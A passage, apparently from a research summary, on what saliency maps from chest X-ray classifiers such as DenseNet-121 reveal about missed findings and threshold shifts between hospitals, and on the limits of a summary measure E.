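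The maps were more informative about diseases that the networks had missed. DenseNet-121's maps concentrated more on the chest when it had missed a finding than when it had correctly reported none. This pattern fits a near miss, in which the evidence was present but too weak to cross the threshold. Confidence already captures most of this information, and E added something useful only after the researchers refitted the combination of the two with labels from the new hospital. They suggest using such labels to adjust the thresholds instead. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 detected less than 1% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the NIH, even though it still ranked the Stanford images well.

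E is a crude summary of a map. It does not distinguish a bright spot in the wrong lung from one on the disease, though a radiologist might. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how radiologists would use the maps, but they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased network.
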